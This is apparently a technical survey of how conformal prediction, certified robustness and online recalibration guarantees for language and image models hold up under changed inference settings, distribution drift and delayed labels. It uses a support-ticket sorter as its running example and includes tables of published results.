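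A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP, which is still unresolved. But NP-hardness doesn't imply that verification must take exponential time. Arguments for that stronger claim often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables, n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

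This has little effect on verification in practice. An exponent of n/log₂ n, for example, grows more slowly than n but still gives about 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 1,000. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Translating a network into a 3-SAT problem can also make the problem much larger.

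Restricting the network can make exact verification easy. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. But such a network can compute only linear functions, which makes it far too limited for language. Interval bounds and randomized smoothing instead avoid the hardness of exact verification because they can fail to certify some stable answers.

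## Controlled tests in which a guarantee's assumptions are broken

When one of a proof's assumptions fails, the proof no longer applies, but its bound may still hold. Only experiments can show how much of the guarantee remains. In the experiments below, researchers changed a condition, such as a model's settings or the layout of its prompts, and measured the effect.

### The same questions under different settings

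If the support company calibrates its ticket sorter and then moves it to cheaper hardware, the conformal guarantee can fail even though the tickets, their correct queues and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied two settings that operators often change. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, and temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability over its possible answers. They tested all 12 combinations of three quantization levels (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) on eight models with up to 7 billion parameters and on four benchmarks.

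With two queues, halving the temperature squares the ratio between their probabilities. If the company calibrated at a temperature of 1 and got a threshold of 0.7, the answer includes every queue with a probability of at least 30%. A ticket's correct queue is therefore included if it gets 35%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same queue gets only 22%, so the answer leaves it out. The calibration scores and the new score now come from different procedures, so they are no longer exchangeable, even though no ticket has changed.

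The largest losses came on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. The table shows averages over the eight models, run at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Source of the threshold | Coverage | Answers returned per question |
|---|---|---|
| The settings in use | 90.2% | 7.1 |
| Another setting, averaged over all 11 | 63.9% | 4.0 |
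| The worst of the other 11 settings | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| All 12 settings pooled | 68.6% | 4.4 |
| The highest of the 12 thresholds | 91.9% | 7.5 |
| The highest threshold among plausible settings | 97.1% | 8.6 |

The mismatched thresholds returned fewer answers, which would look like an improvement to a company that tracked only the size of its answer sets. The pooled threshold also missed the target by a wide margin, but this doesn't contradict its theorem, which guarantees 90% only on average over the mix of settings used for calibration.

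Coverage fell less on the other benchmarks. Under the worst mismatch, it averaged 78.9% on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and 82.7% on DBPedia-14 (classifying encyclopedia entries). On DBPedia-14, the average mismatch lowered coverage to 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B but raised it to 94.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The size and even the direction of the error are therefore hard to predict for a new model.

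Coverage was lowest at low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, average coverage with mismatched thresholds on MMLU-Pro was 64.8% across the three levels of quantization. With 4-bit quantization, it was 84.2% across the four temperatures. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to reduce coverage. These averages can't establish that, because each holds one setting fixed only when the model is used and lets both vary at calibration.

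### Protection against unknown settings

A company that knows its new settings can easily compute a new threshold by running the same 1,000 labelled tickets through the model again. It needs no new labels, because the right answers haven't changed. The two repairs in the last rows of the table are for companies that don't know which settings are in use, perhaps because a provider changes them without notice.

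The simpler fix is to calibrate separately under each of the 12 settings and keep the highest threshold. Raising a threshold can only add answers, so coverage is at least 90% under all 12 settings, though it is not guaranteed under any others.

On MMLU-Pro, this added only 0.4 answers per question, but the test ran at a low temperature, where thresholds already have to be high. It can add more answers at other temperatures. In the ticket example, the threshold of 0.7 at a temperature of 1 corresponds to 0.845 at a temperature of 0.5. If the company uses 0.845 at both temperatures, a ticket rated 80% billing and 20% technical at a temperature of 1 gets both queues instead of only "billing".

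The other repair estimates the settings from the model's output. For each question, it counts how many answers each of the 12 thresholds would return, and a small classifier uses these counts to list the plausible settings. The repair then applies the highest threshold among the listed settings. Because the list may omit the true settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser split the allowed 10% miss rate into 5% for this error and 5% for missing the right answer.

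This method is supposed to be more selective, but in the test it returned more answers than the simpler repair because each threshold has to cover 95% of cases instead of 90%. For two of the Qwen models, coverage was 100% with about 9.5 answers per question, so it returned nearly every option.

### Filters calibrated on another model's claims

Changing the model can break a guarantee in a similar way. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* applies the filter for false claims to systems that give a language model a reference text. Each claim's score estimates how well that text supports the claim. A reply counts as factual only if every claim left after filtering is true.

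The researchers calibrated the filter on either 50 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4 or 50 from the open model that wrote the test replies. With the GPT-4 examples, the factuality of replies from Qwen3-4B could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was greatest on mathematics problems.

Some scoring methods still met the target, but the filter then deleted many more true claims. These methods use small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The methods that worked well on Qwen's replies did not reliably work well on replies from two other small models.

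The test changed the labeller as well as the writer. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the others, so different standards of truth may explain part of the gap. The calibration set was also small. With a set of 50 and a 90% target, the true rate typically varies by about 4 percentage points from one set to another even without any shift, so the larger shortfalls are better evidence than the small ones.

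In a further experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the claims, swapping true ones for false ones. gpt-5-nano wrote a plausible error for each claim, and the researchers kept only the errors that the model rated as ones it might have made itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of replaced claims rose, as we would expect from a measure that allows no errors. For example, if a reply contains three planted claims, a filter that catches 80% of such claims catches all three only about half the time (0.8³ is 51%).

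The researchers then planted false claims in the calibration data too. With 25% false claims in the test replies, planting 10% at calibration left factuality far below the target, while planting 25% raised it back to that level. But the filter also emptied many more replies, and an empty reply counts as factual. If 40 of every 100 replies are empty and overall factuality is 90%, only 50 of the other 60 are factual. Customers who receive an answer therefore get a factual one 83% of the time, less often than the guarantee suggests.

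### Typos and changes of layout

Zhou and colleagues found a way to strengthen the certificate for changes that preserve a request's meaning. Their per-example certificates, described earlier for typos, cover at least 90% of a prompt's randomly altered versions. They also tested changes to the prompt's template on nine classification tasks.

The proof depends on how far the right answer leads on the altered prompts. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average. Under this limit, the average lead must be at least 3.16 times its standard deviation to guarantee that the right answer leads on at least 90% of the altered versions. Suppose the right answer, "billing", leads by 2.0 on a clean ticket but by only 1.2 on average after typos, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average lead would need to be at least 1.58, so the ticket gets no certificate.

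The typos scatter the scores and also lower their average from 2.0 to 1.2. Zhou and colleagues call this shift perturbation-induced bias. They correct it by debiasing, which means fitting a linear formula that predicts the shift from the model's internal features and subtracting the prediction from the scores. If this recovers just half of the lost 0.8 and the scatter stays the same, the average lead is 1.6 and the ticket gets its certificate.

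Debiasing needs no labels and adds almost nothing to the running time, but it requires access to the model's weights and pairs of clean and altered prompts. The table shows how much it strengthened both kinds of guarantee.

| Alteration | Model | Examples certified, before and after | Population guarantee, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% → 17.4% | 0.4% → 8.4% |
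| Layout | Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% → 36.4% | 3.7% → 22.9% |
| Layout | Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% → 55.7% | 2.0% → 37.9% |
| Typos and odd characters | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7% → 29.5% | 9.2% → 15.8% |
| Typos and odd characters | Olmo-3-7B | 8.8% → 13.5% | 3.0% → 4.6% |
| Typos and odd characters | Qwen-3-8B | 32.4% → 63.8% | 19.0% → 42.8% |

Zhou and colleagues also tested the certificates on altered versions of certified examples. Balanced accuracy was close to 100%, above the 90% that the certificate requires. The correction also helped on layouts that were not used to fit it. However, the same random generator produced the typos for both fitting and testing. If the company's new app produces a different pattern of errors, the average and the scatter will change, and a certificate computed from the old values may be wrong.

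Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on clean prompts. For Llama, typos and odd characters reduced balanced accuracy by 21.3%. Debiasing recovered about two-thirds of that loss but lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 16.4%. On these averages, debiasing raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of prompts contain such alterations. For Qwen and changed layouts, the threshold is about 15%.

Early results suggest that the method can also help when a model writes its own answer. Typos and odd characters lowered Qwen's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 34.3 points, and correcting an early layer recovered 69% of those points. Correcting a late layer lowered the score further.

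### Fog, sketches and certified radii

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) studied the same question earlier for images in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They tested smoothed classifiers, which take a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, on photographs altered by fog, blur and other corruptions. They measured the average certified radius, counting a wrong prediction as a radius of zero. The table gives their results for classifiers trained in the standard way, with random noise added to each pixel. ImageNet's photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into 1,000 classes.

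| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Pixel noise, pixelation or compression | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Blur or distortion | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness or contrast | 0.301 | 0.155 |

These figures average over several levels of severity. For some corruptions of CIFAR-10, the radius fell by as much as 56%. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to training on pixel noise, which varies sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas fog varies gradually across an image. Training on a wider range of alterations raised the radius for the fog group on CIFAR-10 to 0.384, still 28% below the same model's radius on unaltered images. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) also treats smaller average radii under domain shift as a problem to solve.

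Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reported in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that certified robustness carries over to new kinds of image. They tested each classifier on a style left out of its training data, using PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average certified radius against pixel changes fell by only about 6%.

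The two findings are compatible because the shifts and the training were different. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several styles, with altered copies of the images, so the classifiers had already learned to ignore some differences in appearance. Resistance to noise, which the smoothing vote depends on, also transferred to an unseen style. At one noise level, training on noisy images raised accuracy on noisy images in that style from 52.7% to 75.1%. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers likewise lost only 6% of their radius on the corruptions most like their training noise.

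The measures may differ too. Alhamoud and colleagues say their average covers correctly classified samples, but the earlier work they follow counts errors as zero. If they left the errors out, their 6% doesn't include the drop in accuracy, from 91.4% on familiar styles to 75.1% on the unseen one in the same noise test.

For their own medical test, they trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth. Certified accuracy against pixel changes fell four times as much as on PACS. Visual similarity didn't predict the loss. By their measure, photographs were the least similar to the other PACS styles, yet the certified radius for some alterations was larger on photographs than on the styles used for training.

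No direct replication of these studies for text seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *AdaptDel*, which presents a recent smoothing method for text, compares results for texts of different lengths. That comparison is relevant to a company whose customers start writing shorter tickets, but it doesn't replace a test on a new domain.

The formula for deleted words gives a smaller radius when the majority is smaller. In the earlier example, billing had 90% of the votes and the radius was four words. If unfamiliar wording reduces the majority to 70%, the radius is two words, and at 55% it is zero. Nobody seems to have tested how much a new product or app would reduce the majority.

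### False certificates and shrinking ones

The certificates in the image studies remained valid even when their radii shrank. Smoothing computes each radius from votes on noisy copies of the image being certified, so a foggy image with a close vote gets a small radius. Apart from rare errors due to random sampling, that radius is valid whatever distribution the image came from. A conformal threshold, in contrast, comes from earlier examples and stays the same when later examples differ from them. On MMLU-Pro, actual coverage fell to 50.8% while the stated coverage remained 90%.

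Speeding up a certificate that would only shrink under distribution shift can produce one that becomes false instead. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces up to 10,000 runs per image with one run of a second network that predicts the vote. It then subtracts a margin for prediction errors, set once by conformal calibration. On image benchmarks, certified accuracy was within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing. But the proof assumes that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the images in use.

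Suppose a text version of the faster method predicts that 95% of the votes will be for billing, subtracts a margin of 5 points, and reports a radius of four words. If the ticket is a marketplace dispute and the real vote would be 65% to 35%, the ordinary method would certify a radius of only one word, so the faster method has overstated the radius. The company can't detect the error without running the full vote.

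A conformal guarantee can also account for distribution shift by including the size of the shift in its statement. *C-GRPO* (2026), a training method that uses conformal thresholds, has a theorem that lowers the guaranteed coverage by up to the total variation distance between the old and new data. With a target of 88% and a distance of 0.2, the guarantee could fall to 68%. In tests with a model calibrated on GSM8K, coverage stayed above the lower bound, even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. This result is less impressive when the distance is large, because the bound is then low.

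Such a bound covers only the kind of shift it measures. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's test, the questions came from the same distribution throughout, so the distance between old and new data was zero. A correction based on that distance would still have left the guarantee at the full 90%.

The difference matters for monitoring because the company can detect shrinking radii on unlabelled tickets but not falling coverage. An average radius published before launch can also become false. For example, Sun and colleagues' figure of 0.461 does not apply to foggy photographs.

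## Observed drift and guarantees that are updated during use

A company that keeps labelling some of its tickets after launch collects a record of its model's recent mistakes. It can use that record to correct a threshold or raise an alarm without knowing how the tickets have changed.

### Drift in real text

Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models get worse at predicting text as its date gets further past the end of their training data.

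Other studies compare sources of text instead of dates. Li and colleagues report that question-answering models trained on Wikipedia do badly on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, which bring both new wording and new topics. A similar shift from Wikipedia to news caused the refusals in Liu and colleagues' SQuAD test. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which toxicity classifiers were least accurate on harmless comments from Black people. A rise in the share of such comments would therefore be a harmful change of proportions.

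*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) has the closest match to the ticket example. A fixed language model with 4 billion parameters reads complaints sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2018 to 2024 and estimates the chance that the company will pay the customer. Payments became rarer over the period, and the model overestimated their likelihood. When it put the chance between 10% and 15%, companies paid in only 5.2% of cases.

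Two kinds of drift could produce this pattern. People may have sent fewer of the complaints that win money, which changes the proportions, or companies may have started refusing claims they once paid, which changes the answers. The fixed reweighting described earlier can correct only for the change in proportions.

Coverage can also fall without any drift in the text if a provider silently changes a model's inference settings, as in Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests.

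### Whether training against edits helps

There is little evidence that training models against adversarial edits also protects them from natural drift. Such protection would let a company prepare for drift without knowing what form it would take. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) calls the question relatively underexplored for text and cites a study of images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

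The positive results mostly concern natural shifts that resemble the training edits. For example, adding random spelling noise to the training data makes translation systems more robust to misspellings. But some models that withstand one pattern of attack fail on another, so a gain in robustness to new topics would be surprising.

Li and colleagues' survey also reports mixed results. Pretraining on more text, and some ways of varying the training examples, improved both adversarial robustness and performance in new domains. Removing training examples that contain misleading shortcuts sometimes made both worse. Adversarial and natural robustness both depend on how much a model has learned about language, so they can rise and fall together even if improving one doesn't improve the other.

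Adversarial training on text can also teach a model wrong answers, because some of the edits it learns to ignore change the right answer. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a check of several editing methods in which many edits changed the right answer or left human readers disagreeing about it. All this evidence predates today's large language models.

### Correcting the level after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no prediction about the drift. It starts with an ordinary conformal threshold and adjusts it after each label:

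α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the level used to set the threshold for ticket t, and γ is the step size. Lowering α(t) raises the threshold and enlarges the answer sets. The error is 1 if the answer set leaves out the right queue and 0 otherwise.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.091. A correct set raises it by 0.001, so nine correct sets cancel one miss.

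The proof takes a few lines. Once the level falls below 0, the method returns every queue and can't miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, it returns no queue and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T tickets gives

average error − α = [α(1) − α(T+1)] / (Tγ).

If the level starts at 0.1, the absolute value of the right side is at most 0.91/(0.01 × T), which is 0.091 after 1,000 labelled tickets and 0.0091 after 10,000.

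Most of this gap is below the target error rate, where it is harmless. The level can fall by at most 0.11 from its starting point, so the average error after 1,000 tickets is at most 11.1%. It could be as low as 0.9% if the level has risen to its maximum.

The proof makes no assumption about the tickets, so it holds when the correct answers change as well as when the wording does. When the company reassigns refunds to a new queue, the misses lower the level until the sets contain that queue. But if 15% of tickets are marketplace disputes and the model has no queue for them, the level keeps falling and the error rate never drops below 15%.

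The update also raises the error rate when the model does better than the target. On the complaints data, adaptive conformal inference covered 90.3% of outcomes against a target of 90%, but returned only 0.92 answers per complaint on average. At least 7% of its sets must therefore have been empty, and these account for most of its misses. A sorter that is wrong on 3.8% of tickets should have a target error rate below 10%, or the method will leave some easy tickets without an answer.

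Correct coverage doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Wang and colleagues used the model to choose which complaints to flag for review, and weighted a missed payment nine times as heavily as a needless review. Flagging every complaint with an estimated chance of payment above 10% gave an average loss of 0.244 per complaint. Adaptive conformal inference reduced the loss to 0.212, and a method that accounts for the two weights when choosing its prediction sets reduced it to 0.202. In the band where companies paid only 5.2% of the time, that method flagged 3.2% of complaints.

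### A good average and a bad week

The equation for the average error also holds for any shorter stretch of tickets. Over K tickets, the error rate is α + (fall in the level)/(Kγ). A short stretch can therefore have an error rate well above α if the level was high when it began.

Suppose 400 easy tickets in a row raise the level from 0.1 to 0.5. If the tickets then change, the method can miss up to 56 in a row before it returns both queues every time. If the company labels 200 tickets a week and the level falls from 0.5 to 0 within one week, that week's error rate is 10% + 0.5/(200 × 0.01) = 35%. If the other 51 weeks average 9.5%, the average for the year is still 10.0%.

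A larger step shortens the run of misses. Starting from a level of 0.1, it takes 12 misses in a row to reach full sets when γ is 0.01, but only 3 when γ is 0.05. However, a larger step also makes the level swing more when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. Coverage over 500-day windows differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, while a fixed level failed badly for one stock, Fannie Mae, during the 2008 financial crisis. This is encouraging, but coverage can still be poor for a week within a 500-day window.

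### Late and missing labels

The calculation above assumes that staff label each ticket before the next one arrives. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies labels that arrive a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of ten tickets, its method in effect runs ten levels, one for tickets 1, 11, 21 and so on, another for tickets 2, 12, 22 and so on. Each level is updated on a tenth of the data, so the bound is ten times as large. For the example above, it is 0.91 after 1,000 tickets, which is vacuous, and 0.091 after 10,000.

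Much of that disadvantage comes from splitting the data. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) instead keeps one level and updates it whenever a label arrives. This gives much smaller bounds in the ticket example. The table shows how far above 10% the average error could be after 10,000 tickets, if γ = 0.01 and every label eventually arrives.

| Longest delay, in tickets | Separate levels | One shared level |
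|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 points | 0.11 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 0.19 points |
| 200 | 22 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | vacuous | 9.1 points |

Neither version can react before the labels arrive. If they take a week and the company receives 200 tickets a week, 200 tickets can arrive under the new conditions before the method adjusts. How much this matters depends on how long those conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt examine the ratio between the delay and the time over which past errors remain informative. This ratio predicted performance well in simulations where errors rose and fell gradually, but less reliably when the size of the errors varied or when conditions switched abruptly between states.

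Missing labels can be worse than late ones. Suppose staff label only tickets whose sets contain both queues. Those sets always contain the right answer, so the company never records a miss. The level rises after every label, the sets shrink, and fewer tickets reach a person, while nobody measures the error on the other tickets. Labelling a random sample avoids this bias, but if staff label one ticket in ten, 1,000 labelled steps take about 10,000 tickets.

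Researchers have begun to design methods for settings where some labels are missing. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers systems that receive a label only when they request one. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers systems that receive the correct label only when their prediction set contained it. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the system can't track every pending case, so it must select which ones to track and for how long.

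### Giving similar prompts more weight

The company might try to react faster by learning most from old tickets that resemble the new one. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested this idea. The method needs an embedding of each prompt before the model answers and a risk score for the answer afterwards.

1. Give each past prompt a weight based on how close its embedding is to the new one.
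2. If the new prompt is unlike the earlier ones, shift weight to the most recent prompts.
3. Set the threshold from the weighted risk scores.
4. When the new score arrives, update the level as in adaptive conformal inference.

The weights don't change the bound on the long-run average, because its proof uses only the last step. They can affect only the method's short-term behavior and how high its thresholds are.

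Opoku and Banahene measured the error rate just after each shift, with a target of 10%. One test used artificial data, and another used GPT-2's continuations of 4,000 prompts, arranged in blocks by prompt toxicity. For toxicity, 90% of continuations scored at most 0.004 in the least toxic block and at most 0.583 in the most toxic block.

| Method | Artificial data: coverage | Artificial data: error after a shift | GPT-2: coverage | GPT-2: error after a shift |
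|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at the start | 33.4% | 80.2% | 86.7% | 14.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without updates | 87.9% | 21.4% | 90.4% | 11.2% |
| Updates with equal weights on recent prompts | 90.1% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 9.5% |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% | 90.6% | 9.7% |

DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès, runs several step sizes and favours those that have worked best. Once Opoku and Banahene compared methods at equal thresholds, it matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings. On the GPT-2 data, equal weights over a longer window did slightly better than PromptShift-CRC, with an error of 9.3%, so PromptShift-CRC's own weights added little. Their main benefit is that the company doesn't have to choose a window, which matters because a badly chosen one did worse in every setting.

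Even the good methods had periods of high error. In the GPT-2 test, PromptShift-CRC's worst run of 120 prompts had an average error rate of 20.4%, twice the target.

A system can also have good coverage and still be useless. On MMLU questions answered by a small Qwen model, all the methods that updated their level reached 90% coverage. But this required a risk threshold near its maximum, and the rule let the model answer fewer than one question in a thousand without intervention.

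The embeddings also failed as a warning signal. The tenth of prompts least like the earlier ones had an error rate 2.4 points higher than the rest on MMLU, but 4.4 points lower in the GPT-2 test. Unfamiliar prompts aren't necessarily riskier, so the company can't replace labels with a measure of novelty.

### A guarantee at every moment

To avoid the bad stretches, the company would need to keep the error below 10% at all times instead of on average. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a growing calibration set. With 90% confidence, the true error rate stays at or below 10% for every threshold the company ever computes.

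Ordinary conformal prediction gives no such guarantee. With 500 labels and a 10% target, the threshold's true error rate has a 48% chance of exceeding 10%, and each recalibration is another chance to exceed it. Hultberg and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. With 1,000 labels, their method picks a threshold that missed at most 6.6% of the labelled tickets, and with 10,000 labels, at most 8.8%. With fewer than 53 labels, it returns every queue. They also prove that no margin that shrinks at a faster rate would keep the guarantee.

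This method needs independent labelled tickets from one fixed distribution, but drift changes the distribution. A version for shifted data allows the tickets in use to have a different distribution from the labelled ones, but it requires the exact density ratios. For the shift from a 90/10 to a 60/40 mix, 1,000 labels give a margin of at least 10.8 points, which exceeds the 10% allowance, so the method still returns every queue. With 10,000 labels, the margin can be as small as 3.4 points. The guarantee covers only one known shift, so the company needs new ratios if the mix keeps changing.

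### Alarms that stay valid while you watch

A simpler aim is to detect when the error rate rises above its limit. A sequential test can be checked after every ticket, whereas an ordinary statistical test checked that often will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) and Timans and colleagues (2025) have developed sequential tests for models in use.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each labelled ticket, it multiplies the stake by

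1 + b × (error − 0.1),

where b is the size of the bet. With b = 2, a miss multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the claim is true, the stake can't grow on average. Ville's inequality, which Hultberg and colleagues also use, then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every ticket, and raise an alarm at 20 with at most a 5% chance of a false one.

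If the error rate jumps to 30%, the alarm sounds after about 20 labelled tickets. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. At 15%, a bet of 2 is so large that the stake shrinks, but a bet of 0.5 raises the alarm after about 250 tickets. At 11%, even the best bet needs about 5,500 tickets.

The test needs only a right-or-wrong verdict on each ticket in a random sample, not density ratios or the text itself. It reacts to any drift that causes errors, but it doesn't identify the cause or repair the threshold.

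A long good period also delays the alarm. After 100 tickets at a 4% error rate, a stake with b = 2 is so small that detecting a jump to 30% takes about 110 extra tickets. The company can start a new test each week instead, but at 5% per test it should expect up to 2.6 false alarms a year. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 cuts that to about one in 20 years, but a new test then needs about 45 labelled tickets to detect the jump.
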